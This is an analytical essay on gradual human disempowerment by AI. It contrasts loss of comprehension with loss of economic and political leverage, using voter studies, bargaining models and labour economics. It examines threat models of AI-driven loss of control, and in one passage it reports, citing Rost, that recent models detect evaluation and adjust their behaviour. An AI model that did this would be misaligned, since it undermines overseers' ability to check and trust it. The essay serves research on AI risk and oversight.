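# Whether People Lose Control of AI-Run Systems by Ceasing to Understand Them or by Ceasing to Be Needed

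## Two accounts of how people could lose control

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems take over the work and decisions that people now handle. It differs from the older idea of AI takeover, in which machines seize power suddenly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the concept in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*, and it has since reached the general press, for instance in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026). Writers on the subject mostly agree that human influence would decline but are much less clear about why. People might lose control because they stop understanding the systems that govern their lives, or because those systems can run without them, however well people understand them.

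Two imaginary citizens illustrate the difference. The first lives in a country where software decides on benefits, permits and tax audits. It turns down her claim for housing support, and neither she nor the official at the desk can work out why, so she cannot tell whether the refusal was a mistake or which policy produced it. But she is still needed, because she is a nurse her hospital cannot replace and her taxes help to fund the state. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) mentions a similar real case, in which AI in the Netherlands wrongly flagged benefits applicants for fraud.

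The second citizen has read the rules and the code, understands them fully, and can predict each decision. But his state gets its money from taxes on AI companies, fights with drones and runs its offices with software. When it cuts his pension, he knows it is because nobody with power loses anything if he goes without.

History gives some support to the second account. In *Tearing at the Seams?*, von Knebel (2026) reviewed the research on why elites shared power and concluded that they tended to extend the vote when they needed something from ordinary people, such as soldiers, taxes to pay for wars, or an educated workforce. Most of Europe's universal suffrage laws came around major wars. He doubts the rival explanation that rulers mainly feared an armed public, since countries with many guns are not noticeably more democratic. The timing of the suffrage laws is only a correlation, but if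 rulers shared power even partly because they needed people, automation removes that reason.

### What people would be losing

Following Kulveit and colleagues, this report defines disempowerment as the loss of the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. It is relative when people stay well off but lose influence, and absolute when they cannot secure even basic needs. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, draws a similar distinction. In his terms, humans are disenfranchised when they lack influence over the shape of civilisation, and incapacitated when they lose the capacity to find food and shelter, form social ties and build a good life. (His third form, domination, is one party's illegitimate power over another.) If the second citizen's state had raised his pension instead of cutting it, he would be disenfranchised but comfortable.

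The definition of control in Chin and colleagues helps explain why that counts as a loss. On their view, people are in control if they can set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and a goal does not count if it was a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise by wanting it. Similarly, a person who is kept comfortable whatever she does has no control over her comfort, and she has no means of restoring it if it stops.

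*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores effective human agency from 0 to 1 and distinguishes a low score from a high chance that the loss of agency is permanent. Permanent disempowerment requires both the loss of influence and the lasting absence of any realistic way to restore it. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) uses a narrower term, "situational disempowerment", for what can happen to individuals in their dealings with chatbots. It connects this to the larger process by suggesting that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone while producing work that reflects human values less and less.

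### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues build their argument from six claims.

1. Governments, markets and other large systems respond to what people do, and at present they serve human preferences fairly well. Nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep them in line. One is explicit control, as when people vote or choose what to buy. The other is implicit: the systems run on human labour and thought, and this ties them to human needs.
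3. If AI supplies the labour and thought instead, both of these ties weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another. Economic power can shape regulation, for example, and regulation can create more economic power, so a failure in one makes failures elsewhere worse.
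6. If several systems drift together, people will probably end up disempowered, perhaps so far that they cannot sustain or protect themselves. Kulveit and colleagues count this as an existential catastrophe.

The argument depends mostly on its third claim, in which the systems come to rely less on people. This could happen even if people understood the systems as well as before. Less reliance weakens explicit control as well as implicit control. Shoppers can steer production only by spending money, which most people earn as wages. People may still be able to vote, but a government that needs neither their taxes nor their service risks less by ignoring them. The same reasoning applies to culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a largely sceptical response, credits the paper with observing that cultures have so far had to keep people economically productive, and therefore alive. Once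 AI makes human labour obsolete, cultures can change without that limit.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument is about need, but they also describe economies too complex for people to follow and laws that have grown beyond what people can make sense of. They compare the position people could end up in to that of cattle, which neither understand nor influence the system that feeds them. The comparison is slightly awkward for an argument about need, because a farm does need its cattle, but the cattle have no way to withhold what the farm takes from them.

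Other writers have tended to take up the half of the argument about need. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) restates the argument that governments will grow less responsive to citizens because they will no longer need citizens' support, but leaves out the part about understanding. Bales gives that part a single sentence, noting that the spread of AI into more and more settings could make the world so complex that people struggle to understand it and to shape what happens. He then sets the possibility aside and turns to takeover.

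People also disagree about whether either loss could occur if AI systems did what they were told. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that these paths still depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its operators do not want. But David Duvenaud, a co-author of the six claims, argued in an August 2025 interview that humanity could lose control even with AIs that faithfully follow their operators. The outcome depends largely on who those operators are. An AI that is perfectly loyal to a ministry or a company does nothing for the second citizen, who operates neither. If everyone had a loyal and capable AI of their own, the first citizen's problem might shrink considerably, but the second citizen would still have nothing that anyone wanted.

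Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, raises a different objection. In his reading, Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with no serious opposition. He expects people to interpret what is happening, organise and fight well before the process is complete. This is a fair criticism of the scenario as a forecast. It also gives understanding a role that the argument from need leaves out, because people who see the loss coming can act while others still depend on them, whereas the same insight ten years later might help them very little.

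### The leverage account on its own

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives the argument from need in a much purer form. It argues that powerful actors, meaning states, companies and bureaucracies with enough resources to shape other people's lives, look after ordinary people out of self-interest rather than kindness. People yield a return through taxes or profits, and through votes or credible threats they can affect whether the powerful stay in power. On this account, that is why states build schools and courts, and why technology companies have done their engineers' laundry.

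AI that can do any job removes the return on investing in people. In the sequence Drago and Laine describe, companies first stop hiring at the bottom, then cut the layers above, until some boards run firms with no human employees (they label this last stage their most speculative). States come to depend on taxes from AI companies and their corporate customers, while companies sell to states and to one another. Most people have no wages, so they stop being customers too. Drago and Laine call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of oil states, and suggest that it is taking hold if state budgets come to depend on AI companies as oil states depend on oil. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of the average OECD state's revenue.

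The Intelligence Curse argues that parents may still want human teachers, but nobody with money will have a reason to fund the school. This is its response to the common objection that people will always want humans to do some jobs, such as teaching.

AI weakens the political motive as well. Drago and Laine expect surveillance good enough to spot nearly every threat to a regime, and cheap autonomous drones that an uprising could not beat. In their account, votes remain effective for longer. They think democracy is probably a precondition for escaping the curse, and their remedies include strengthening it, so they must believe that people can keep the power to remove a government after they are no longer economically needed.

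The mechanism does not depend on people failing to understand it. Even if everyone had read the essays and understood the economics, their incentives would be the same. Limited understanding does matter near the top of the company, where boards replace chief executives partly because AI can track everything the firm does and a human cannot. But even there, executives lose their posts because they have become less useful than the AI.

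Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, holds much the same view. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he argued that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that the social contract may stop working if this economic leverage disappears. People who accept the leverage account disagree about what gives the public its leverage. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the link between paying taxes and having a voice matters much. He thinks the public's influence rests roughly on what it could do if ignored: strike, rebel, vote, or not be around to do the work.

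### Telling the two apart

Choosing between the accounts requires finding the operative variable, the factor that alters a group's influence when it changes and the other factors stay fixed. Philosophers of science call this an interventionist test of causation. Suppose the first citizen gets a full and plain explanation of her refusal and nothing else changes. If she can now get the decision reversed, comprehension was the operative variable for her. Suppose the second citizen acquires a skill that his state cannot do without, but learns nothing new about how the state works. If his pension comes back, the operative variable was leverage, the ability to win terms from others who would lose something if he withheld what he has.

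The result can depend on where the other factor stands. As a toy model, score comprehension *C* and leverage *L* from 0 to 1, and let influence be only as great as the smaller of the two:

*I* = min(*C*, *L*)

With *C* = 0.9 and *L* = 0.2, influence is 0.2. Raising *C* to 1 leaves influence unchanged, while raising *L* to 0.4 doubles it. If the two starting scores were swapped, only teaching people more would help. Under this model, the two accounts would agree about what control requires and disagree only about which factor people lose first. The opposite model, *I* = max(*C*, *L*), lets either factor make up for the other, so a group would have to lose both before it lost its influence.

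The models differ over which conditions are necessary for influence and which are sufficient. A condition is necessary if no group has influence without it, and sufficient if every group that meets it has influence. One clear counterexample can refute either kind of claim. Comprehension is not necessary if some group steers a system it does not understand, and it is not sufficient if there is a group of experts whom everyone can ignore without consequence.

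Chin and colleagues argue that control has two necessary conditions. They describe control as a loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, in which the decision-maker must have a good model of what it is trying to change and the intervention must be strong enough to matter. This is persuasive as engineering, but it doesn't establish that the people who want to stay in control must have the good model themselves. The framework allows whoever sets the goals to be entirely separate from the system that pursues them, so the model could belong to an adviser, an agency or a machine. Some understanding must exist somewhere in the loop. Whether those people must have it is an empirical question, and there is some historical evidence on it.

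Crossing the two factors gives four cells, with one historical group in each.

| | Others need the group | Others do not need the group |
|---|---|---|
| **The group understands the system** | Enslaved plantation workers | Skilled textile workers whose trades machines took over |
| **The group does not understand the system** | Rulers dependent on expert officials | Infants |

The columns record whether each group is needed, which is not the same as having leverage, because leverage also requires the ability to withhold what is needed. The simplest leverage account treats being needed as enough, so it predicts that both groups in the left-hand column have influence and both in the right-hand column lack it. A pure comprehension account predicts that the upper row has influence and the lower row does not. The two accounts therefore make opposite predictions about the textile workers and the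 rulers. They make the same predictions about the enslaved workers and the infants, so a contrary result for either group would count against both accounts.

Real groups also differ in law, size and weapons, so comparing them never isolates a single factor. Better evidence comes from a group that moves from one cell to another while little else changes, as when a new machine arrives and the workers beside it know exactly what it does.

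## What people must understand in order to steer a system

The rows of that table sort groups by whether they understand a system, but people use "understand" for at least four different abilities. Suppose a tax office uses software to choose whom to audit. A café owner can predict some of its choices because she has noticed that businesses taking mostly cash are audited every other year. An engineer can explain the choices by naming the patterns in a tax return that raise its score. A plumber who was fined even though he paid what he owed can judge that the result is bad for him. His accountant knows where to intervene: which form to send, which appeals officer reads it, and which parliamentary committee worries the tax office.

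People often have one of these abilities without the others. The accountant may win appeals for thirty years without knowing how the software works, and the engineer may never ask whether the audits are fair. Comprehension, in the sense that matters for control, means knowing enough about a system to tell whether it serves you and what would change it. Prediction and explanation are useful mainly for judging a system and intervening in it, though sometimes people can't do either without them. The nurse whose housing claim the software turned down cannot judge the refusal, because nobody can explain it to her.

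The political scientists Arthur Lupia and Mathew McCubbins set a similar standard. According to Newswise (1998), their work holds that a reasoned choice requires being able to predict the consequences of one's actions, which takes much less than full information. For example, people buy houses knowing almost nothing about the neighbours.

It also matters who has the understanding. It is individual when one person has it, and collective when it is spread among the members of a group. It is delegated when a person relies on an expert, an institution or a machine that they cannot fully check. COMPAS, a tool American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, illustrates all three. Its maker treats the method as a trade secret, so defendants cannot inspect it. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) recounts that the news organisation ProPublica nevertheless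 documented that Black defendants were nearly twice as likely to get a false high-risk rating. No defendant could have found this in his own file, because the pattern appears only across many cases. The reporters found it without the formula, and readers who trusted them then knew it by delegation.

### The argument from comprehension

According to the comprehension account, people lose control because they stop understanding. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

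1. People can keep a system on course only if they can detect its errors.
2. They can detect its errors only if they understand it.
3. Systems run by AI will outrun people's understanding.
4. So people will lose control of those systems.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since someone whom an unchecked system happens to treat well is lucky rather than in control.

The third also has good support. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, Danaher (2016) uses "algocracy" for government organised around computer algorithms, which shape what the people inside it can see and do. He separates two complaints about such systems. The privacy complaint is that they collect and use people's data in secret. The opacity complaint is that the systems' reasoning may be beyond human understanding even when nobody is hiding anything.

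His example is an Amazon warehouse. People have traditionally stocked warehouses by putting similar items together. Amazon's software gives each item a barcode and sends it to whichever shelf has space, so different products end up side by side, and workers need an algorithm to plot a route to the items in an order. Everyone can understand that the purpose is efficiency, but no human could keep track of the barcodes and the free shelf space.

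Danaher expects the same thing to happen in government, for three reasons. Companies and agencies will fight to keep their secrets. Machine-learning systems form their own rules from data, and their programmers often cannot say why they produced a particular output. New algorithms are also built on ones written by other teams, so even someone capable of working out the whole system would need a very long time to do it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues add speed and competition to these reasons in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a version of the paper behind the six claims. They think AI labour will probably be too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and that companies insisting on strict human oversight will lose ground to those that do not. If they are right about competition, people may give up even the understanding they could have kept, because keeping it would put their companies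 at a disadvantage.

Danaher concludes from this that growing reliance on algorithms threatens legitimacy, a government's right to exercise authority over people. He does not conclude that people lose control. He argues that legitimate procedures must let people take part in them and comprehend them, and that algorithms limit both. For him, comprehension requires more than knowing that the tax software picks out likely evaders. Citizens must be able to scrutinise the factors it uses, though not in very fine detail, because anything less fails to respect them as moral equals.

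That may be right about legitimacy, but it seems too strong as a condition for control. Amazon's managers cannot follow the storage algorithm either, but they can see whether orders go out faster and replace the algorithm if not. The workers face the same opacity without having that choice, so opacity cannot explain the difference between the two groups. Danaher considers the related objection that the real threat comes from the people who design and commission these systems. He answers that rule by a knowledgeable few would also be illegitimate, and that the systems may become too complex for even those few to understand. The second answer matters more for control, because if the managers could no longer tell whether the warehouse was doing well, they would have lost control too.

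The democratic theorist Robert Dahl set a standard closer to what control needs. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he made "enlightened understanding" one of his criteria for a democratic process, meaning that citizens should have adequate and equal opportunities to find out, in the time available, which choice would best serve their interests. This criterion requires an opportunity to learn rather than actual knowledge, and citizens need to learn whether a choice is good for them, not how the system works. Dahl listed equal votes and control of the agenda as separate criteria, so he clearly did not think understanding would be enough without power.

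### Poorly informed voters

The second premise, that detecting errors takes understanding, is the most doubtful of the three. Democracies have always depended on voters who know little about policy, so we can check whether ignorance stops people from choosing what serves them.

In November 1988, Californians voted on five rival propositions about car insurance, after campaigns that spent over $80 million. Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, surveyed Los Angeles voters as they left the polls. He tested whether they knew what each proposition would do (such as which would limit lawyers' fees) and where the insurance industry stood. He then compared well-informed voters with two groups of poorly informed ones, those who knew the industry's position and those who did not.

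Poorly informed voters who knew the insurance industry's position voted much like well-informed voters. On Proposition 103, which promised to cut rates by 20%, the two groups differed by less than one percentage point, while poorly informed voters who did not know the industry's position differed from the well-informed by about 49 points. On Proposition 101, the latter gap was only about 8 points, but so few people supported that proposition that there was little room for a larger one. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State Election Returns*, Proposition 101 won 13.3% of the statewide vote, while Proposition 103 was the only one of the five to pass, with 51.1%. The vote on Proposition 103 was close enough that voters' knowledge of the industry's position could well have affected the outcome.

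Lupia's measure of knowledge was rather generous, because it counted a blank as correct wherever the right answer was "no". Some people who skipped questions therefore counted as well informed. With stricter scoring, the first two groups match less closely, but the voters who did not know the industry's position still differ from them much more.

A more basic problem is that Lupia used the well-informed voters as his yardstick without checking whether they had voted for what they wanted. Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins checked this in *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*. Their student volunteers interviewed 1,002 San Diego voters on election day in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have made California's utilities generate half their power from renewable sources by 2025. Early in the interview, the volunteers asked whether people favoured a large increase in renewable power even at higher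 prices. Later they asked how people had voted. They also asked two factual questions about the proposition and one about the power companies' position on it.

People who knew that the power companies opposed the measure again voted like people who knew the facts. But neither group was better at matching its votes to its preferences than people who knew none of this. About a quarter of the sample voted against their own stated preference, and most of them supported renewable power but voted no. Burnett (2010), in *Voter Competency, Information, and Campaign Effects in Representative and Direct Democracy*, also studied San Diego votes on gambling, abortion and same-sex marriage, and concluded that most voters make reasoned choices however much they know about the policy.

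Knowledge may still be useful. Only 2.4% of the voters, fewer than 25 people, answered all three questions about Proposition 7 correctly, so the survey could easily have missed a real benefit. Some voters may also have learned the facts, made up their minds and then forgotten them, as Burnett and colleagues acknowledge. Still, both surveys count against the second premise in its simple form, since many people who could not describe a policy voted much as they would have if they had been able to.

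However, voting on a proposition is easier than steering a system. Somebody else had already turned the anger about premiums into five remedies, and the voters only had to choose yes or no on each. Finding an error that nobody had pointed out, or working out where to intervene, would have required people who knew the insurance business.

### What makes a shortcut work

A defender of the comprehension account can reply that the shortcut worked only because somebody did understand the propositions. Voters could learn from the insurers' position only because the insurers knew what each proposition would cost them and voters knew roughly what insurers wanted. Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, also backed Proposition 103. In *Nader’s Proposal Is Sole Insurance Plan Favored*, a Los Angeles Times report on a pre-vote poll, 70% of voters viewed him favourably and 17% unfavourably, and he seemed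 to account for much of the measure's appeal.

*Models from The Democratic Dilemma* (Lupia, 2004) sets out a mathematical model of this idea that Lupia developed with McCubbins. An adviser tells a voter that a proposal is better or worse than the alternative, and he can lie. The voter is unsure whether he knows the answer and whether he shares her interests. An adviser who knows the answer tells the truth if he shares her interests and lies if his interests conflict with hers. Lupia and McCubbins proved that, with no outside checks, the voter can learn from the advice only if the probability that they share interests is above 0.5 and there is some chance that the adviser knows something she does not.

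To see why, suppose the adviser certainly knows the answer, and the voter thinks the proposal is equally likely to be better or worse. The advice is then true with probability *c*. If *c* = 0.8, she will be right four times in five by following it, and if *c* = 0.5 she might as well toss a coin. Below 0.5 she could try doing the opposite of what he recommends, but an adviser who expected this would change his advice. (Californians could safely vote against the insurers because the insurers had to spend tens of millions of dollars to get their way, which made it hard to pretend that they wanted something else.)

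Institutions can make up for a lack of trust. Suppose that, with probability *v*, someone checks the advice and replaces it with the truth. The voter then hears the truth with probability

*v* + (1 − *v*)*c*

With *c* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.5, this comes to 0.65, so she can use advice from someone who is probably against her. Penalties for lying can have a similar effect. Lupia and McCubbins tested the model in a laboratory, where people earned a dollar for each coin toss they predicted correctly and sometimes had an adviser who profited from their mistakes. Lupia concludes that, across a range of experimental conditions, people can choose competently without knowing the details. *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes*, Lupia's earlier doctoral thesis (1991), showed that rational voters who lack certain kinds of information can vote for the outcome they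 like least, which leaves them open to manipulation by wealthy interests.

Checking the advice also takes understanding, so verification only moves that requirement to another person. Checking may also be harder with an AI than with an insurance company. Rost points out that recent models can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour, and that even full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve the problem. This lowers *v* in the formal model. It is also much harder to estimate *c* for an AI adviser than for an insurer, whose aims anyone can guess.

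The second premise therefore holds in an amended form. Some party must understand the system, and the people the system affects must either know that party's interests or be able to detect its lies. The same is true for ministers and shareholders who rely on experts. People could then lose control without understanding any less than they do today, if their advisers' interests changed or the checks on those advisers stopped working.

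### Finding a fault and being able to punish it

Good advice does not give people the power to act on it. Theorists of accountability treat knowledge and power as separate conditions. Rost uses a scheme by the political scientist Mark Bovens, in which accountability requires information about what an agent does, debate in which the agent must justify itself before a competent body, and judgment, which includes the ability to impose consequences if overseers are not satisfied. The comprehension account concerns the loss of information, while the leverage account concerns the loss of the power to impose consequences, which depends on having something to withhold or some force to apply. Debate requires a little of both understanding and leverage, since somebody must understand the agent's answers and the agent must have a reason to give them.

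Rost finds that all three conditions are met at the US Food and Drug Administration, which by early 2025 had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Reviewers see the evidence before a device goes on sale, a public database collects reports of harm, advisory committees meet in public, and the agency can recall a device or withdraw its authorisation. With COMPAS, trade secrecy blocks access to information, and no regular forum requires the developer to answer for mistakes.

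Judgment still gives people some control over COMPAS. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify how the tool reached its scores, but it required written warnings about the tool's limits and barred judges from letting a score determine a sentence. Several other jurisdictions have restricted such tools or stopped using them. These measures are blunt, and a court cannot repair the formula without seeing it. Still, the court could limit the tool's use without understanding how it worked, because it had authority over the people who used it.

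This fits a broader pattern across the six arrangements Rost compares, which range from sentencing tools to AI companies' voluntary commitments. Safeguards that depend on following a system's reasoning come under strain more consistently than the ability to correct or halt it from outside. Rost offers this pattern as a hypothesis because he made all the ratings himself and the most capable AI in his sample also has some of the weakest institutions overseeing it. The hypothesis is still useful because it suggests that people can keep power over a system after they stop understanding it.

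Chin and colleagues divide control more finely. Besides the loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, they list three requirements. People must be able to change their goals as well as set them. They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way, which cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, calls "requisite variety". And the parts of the system they rely on must have goals that fit their own. A lack of understanding mostly harms the loop, where measurements may be biased, too coarse or too late. But people who understand a problem can still fail for lack of capacity. A tax appeals office, for example, could detect every wrongful audit and have only enough staff to reopen fifty cases a year.

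Chin and colleagues also point out that people can lose control at a low level and keep it at a higher one. A city's residents may have no idea how software plans their bus routes and still control whether they can get to work, as long as they notice when the buses stop coming and can make the city act. Most of what people can't understand about AI-run systems could be at the lower level. At the higher level, people usually know when they are cold, hungry or stranded. Whether they can do anything about it depends on whether somebody would lose by ignoring them, and on whether they realise it.

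## How being needed becomes bargaining power

Bargaining theory can be used to calculate what a group gains from being needed. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) considers two parties, such as an employer and a labour union, who can both gain by cooperating but disagree about how to divide the gains. Each has a fallback, which is what it gets if they reach no agreement. Nash set out conditions that a reasonable settlement should meet, such as that no other deal would be better for both parties and that parties in identical positions get the same. He proved that only one settlement meets all his conditions, the one that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their fallbacks. If they are simply dividing money, each gets its fallback plus half of what remains after both fallbacks are subtracted.

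Suppose that workers and their employer together produce 100. The workers' fallback is 10, from odd jobs and savings, and the employer's is *f*, which is what it could make with machines instead. The workers' share is then

10 + (100 − *f* − 10)/2

If the machines are poor and *f* = 20, the workers get 45. If *f* = 80, they get 15. Once *f* exceeds 90, no division of the 100 can give both sides more than their fallbacks, so they make no deal and the workers get only their 10. The workers may be as skilled and hard-working as ever, but the employer needs them less.

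The formula doesn't include how much the workers understand. Workers who could have designed the machines get the same 15 as workers who have never looked inside one. But Nash assumed that both sides were highly rational and equally good at bargaining, and that each had "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other". His result therefore shows that understanding cannot save people whose work has a cheap substitute. It doesn't rule out harm from ignorance, because a union that doesn't know what its employer stands to lose may ask for too little.

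The formula also shows why being needed may not be enough to give workers power. Anyone who can punish workers for stopping can push their fallback far below zero, which helps explain why slaves and serfs had so little power even though they were needed.

### Two paths as machines improve

In Nash's formula, every improvement in the machines reduces what the workers get, but a later result implies that early improvements may not. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes a game in which two sides take turns making offers and both dislike delay. If they are equally patient and the offers come quickly, they split the money about equally. Ken Binmore, Avner Shaked and John Sutton studied a version in which either side, after refusing an offer, can end the talks for good and take its best option elsewhere. They proved that this outside option makes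 no difference unless it is worth more than the share its holder would have got without it. If it is worth more, its holder gets exactly what the option is worth, and the other side gets the rest.

With *f* = 20, the workers and the employer therefore get 50 each. The workers can ignore the employer's threat to walk away, because no sensible employer would give up 50 to get 20. With *f* = 80, the threat is believable, so the employer gets 80 and the workers get 20. *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory* (Muthoo, 2000) gives the example of a woman about to sell her house for £60,000. A rival offer of £59,000 doesn't help her, but an offer of £65,000 forces the first buyer to match it.

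The two models give the workers quite different paths as the machines improve:

| Employer's fallback | Workers' share under Nash's formula | Workers' share under the outside-option result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55 | 50 |
| 20 | 45 | 50 |
| 40 | 35 | 50 |
| 60 | 25 | 40 |
| 80 | 15 | 20 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |

On the second path, pay stays level until the machines alone can produce half of what the factory makes, then falls twice as fast as on the first. Workers who judged their position by their pay would get no warning before the fall began.

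Which path is more realistic depends on whether the employer can use the machines during the talks or only after ending them. Wickelgren (2004) explains in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* that Nash's formula suits a fallback that a party can enjoy while bargaining, and the outside-option result suits one that requires ending the talks. The woman selling her house can live in it while she haggles, but she can't keep haggling after selling it to somebody else. Similarly, machines that keep a factory running during a strike weaken the workers' bargaining position from the start, while a plan to replace the whole workforce permanently doesn't affect pay until it is better for the employer than the existing bargain. Many employers will have some ability to do both, so wages may fall a little at first and more later.

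Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein point out that the outside-option result can also fail if a party can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as in a quick deal over the telephone. That party's threat that its offer is final may then work even when its outside option is poor.

Experiments give the result some support. In *An Outside Option Experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989), the result predicted people's deals better than the usual application of Nash's formula. In *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2017), people earned their fallbacks by doing a repetitive task. In theory, each extra dollar of fallback should have raised a person's settlement by fifty cents. It usually raised it by less, because people were drawn to equal splits. But about a quarter of the time, one person's fallback was more than half the total, so that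 person would have lost money by agreeing to an equal split. When people in this position could negotiate freely, rather than each making a single demand, they exploited their advantage about as fully as the theory predicts.

This suggests that a norm of fair division could protect workers only until machines become good. However, the subjects were individuals bargaining over small sums, and a company with shareholders may care less about equal splits to begin with.

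### Dependence without understanding

A party can also reduce its need for the other side temporarily. Muthoo notes that the side hurt less by delay tends to get the better deal, which is why unions build up strike funds and firms stockpile goods. Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board store a year's worth of coal so that the government could outlast the miners' union. While the coal lasted, the country could do without much of the miners' work. Machines that could do the mining would have the same effect indefinitely.

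The sociologist Richard Emerson gave a more general account of this kind of power in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962), which argued that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. B's dependence increases with how much B wants what A controls, and decreases with how easily B can get it elsewhere. Power is therefore a feature of a relationship and not of a person. The nurse whose housing claim the software rejected has power over her hospital because it cannot replace her, but she may have none over the company that wrote the software.

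In one of Emerson's examples, two children have only each other to play with and take turns deciding what to do. A third child moves into the neighbourhood and makes friends with the first but not the second. The second child still depends on the first as much as before, but the first now has somebody else to play with. Emerson predicted that the first child would slowly come to dominate the second, perhaps without any of them understanding what was happening. This is only a thought experiment, but in the leverage account AI plays the part of the third child.

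Emerson listed four changes that can restore the balance. The weaker party can want less from the stronger one, or find what it wants elsewhere. It can give the stronger party more reason to value the relationship, often by offering status. Or it can join with others in the same position, so that the stronger party has nobody else to turn to. Unions use this last method, and automation directly weakens it because a union can recruit the people an employer might hire instead, but not software. People can still want less whatever machines can do, which protects them from the powerful but gives them no say over what the powerful do.

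### Why a needed group may not act

The bargaining models treat the workers as a single party. In practice, thousands of people have to stop work together, and each may prefer to let the others do it. Suppose a strike by 10,000 workers would cost each striker $500 in lost pay and, if it succeeded, win every worker $2,000. They would all be better off if they all went on strike. But if one worker's participation raises the chance of success by only 1 in 10,000, joining the strike gains her an average of 20 cents and costs her $500.

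*The Logic of Collective Action* (Olson, 1965) argues that rational, self-interested people in large groups will not act for their common interest unless somebody forces them to or offers them a separate reward for taking part. Olson thought that unions usually need some form of compulsory membership to survive. He listed migrant farm workers, taxpayers and consumers among the groups that had failed to organise, although other people plainly need all of them.

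Olson added that his conclusion holds even when everyone in the group agrees on the goal and on how to reach it. This complicates the simple forms of both accounts, because a group can be needed, and its members can all understand exactly what they should do about it, and they may still do nothing. To have leverage, the group needs a way to act together as well as something to withhold.

People sometimes join protests and movements that, by Olson's reasoning, they should leave to others. He accepted that his theory did little to explain mass movements or people devoted to lost causes. He also thought that small groups could cooperate voluntarily to some extent. If automation made an economy depend on a few hundred technicians, they might find it much easier to organise than millions of office workers did. But they would be bargaining for themselves and might do nothing for everyone else.

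### What people can withhold

Work is only one source of leverage. The main sources differ in who would lose if people withheld them and in what could make them worthless.

| What people can withhold | Who would lose | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Employers | Machines that do the same work for less |
| Taxes | Governments | Revenue that does not come from citizens' work |
| Military service | Governments at war | Autonomous weapons |
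| Purchases | Sellers | Customers losing their incomes, or firms selling mainly to one another |
| Votes | Politicians | Elections that cannot remove a government |
| Peace, through riots, blockades or sabotage | Anyone who relies on order | Better surveillance and policing |
| Access to property they own, such as land, shares or computing power | Firms that need the property | Seizure, or rules that strip owners of their say |

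Several sources of bargaining power tend to disappear together, because people who lose their wages also pay less tax and buy less. People who are no longer productive can still vote and own property, but they depend on courts, officials and police to enforce those rights.

Votes are also less exposed to the problem Olson identified. He suggested that many people vote, even though a single vote almost never changes the result, because the effort is too small for them to consider. The same people will not give money or time to their party. A large group that could never organise a strike may therefore still be able to vote out a government.

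Disruption differs from other sources of bargaining power because it worsens the other side's fallback instead of withholding a benefit. If workers could blockade the automated factory and reduce the employer's fallback from 80 to 50, their share under Nash's formula would rise from 15 to 30, even though they would be no more useful to the employer.

### A wage without leverage

People may have no leverage even when somebody pays them to work, and a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo shows why. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) imagines an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as the knowledge of how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. He assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit.

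Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from "supplementary" work, which does not. Producing energy and advancing science are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, either alone or alongside people. People may keep some supplementary work to themselves, but only because their wages are too low to make automating it worthwhile.

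In the simplest case, where all work is a bottleneck, total output ends up as

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*)

Here *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replicate everyone's work, and *A* is the output from each unit of computing power. The plus sign means that after AGI, people just add to what the computers produce. Before AGI, the relationship can be closer to multiplication, with computers producing little or nothing without workers.

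Wages then settle at the cost of the computing power that would replace the worker, so total wages are *AH*. Suppose *A* is 1 and *H* is 100. When *Q* is also 100, output is 200 and workers get half of it. When *Q* grows to 9,900, output is 10,000 and workers still get 100, which is now 1%. As computing power keeps growing, labour's share of income approaches zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second and that the world's computers might eventually perform 10^54, so the share could become extremely small.

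Restrepo proves that if skill and computing power are the only scarce resources, total wages would be at least as high after AGI as before, because people could otherwise set up a zone without AGI and work as they used to. Wages could fall if people and data centres also had to compete for land and energy, although he expects AGI to help expand the supply of both. Some people can lose pay even if total wages don't fall. Wages adjust gradually if a shortage of computing power is what holds automation back. But if computing power is already plentiful when the algorithms are developed, people can suddenly lose a large part of their pay when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

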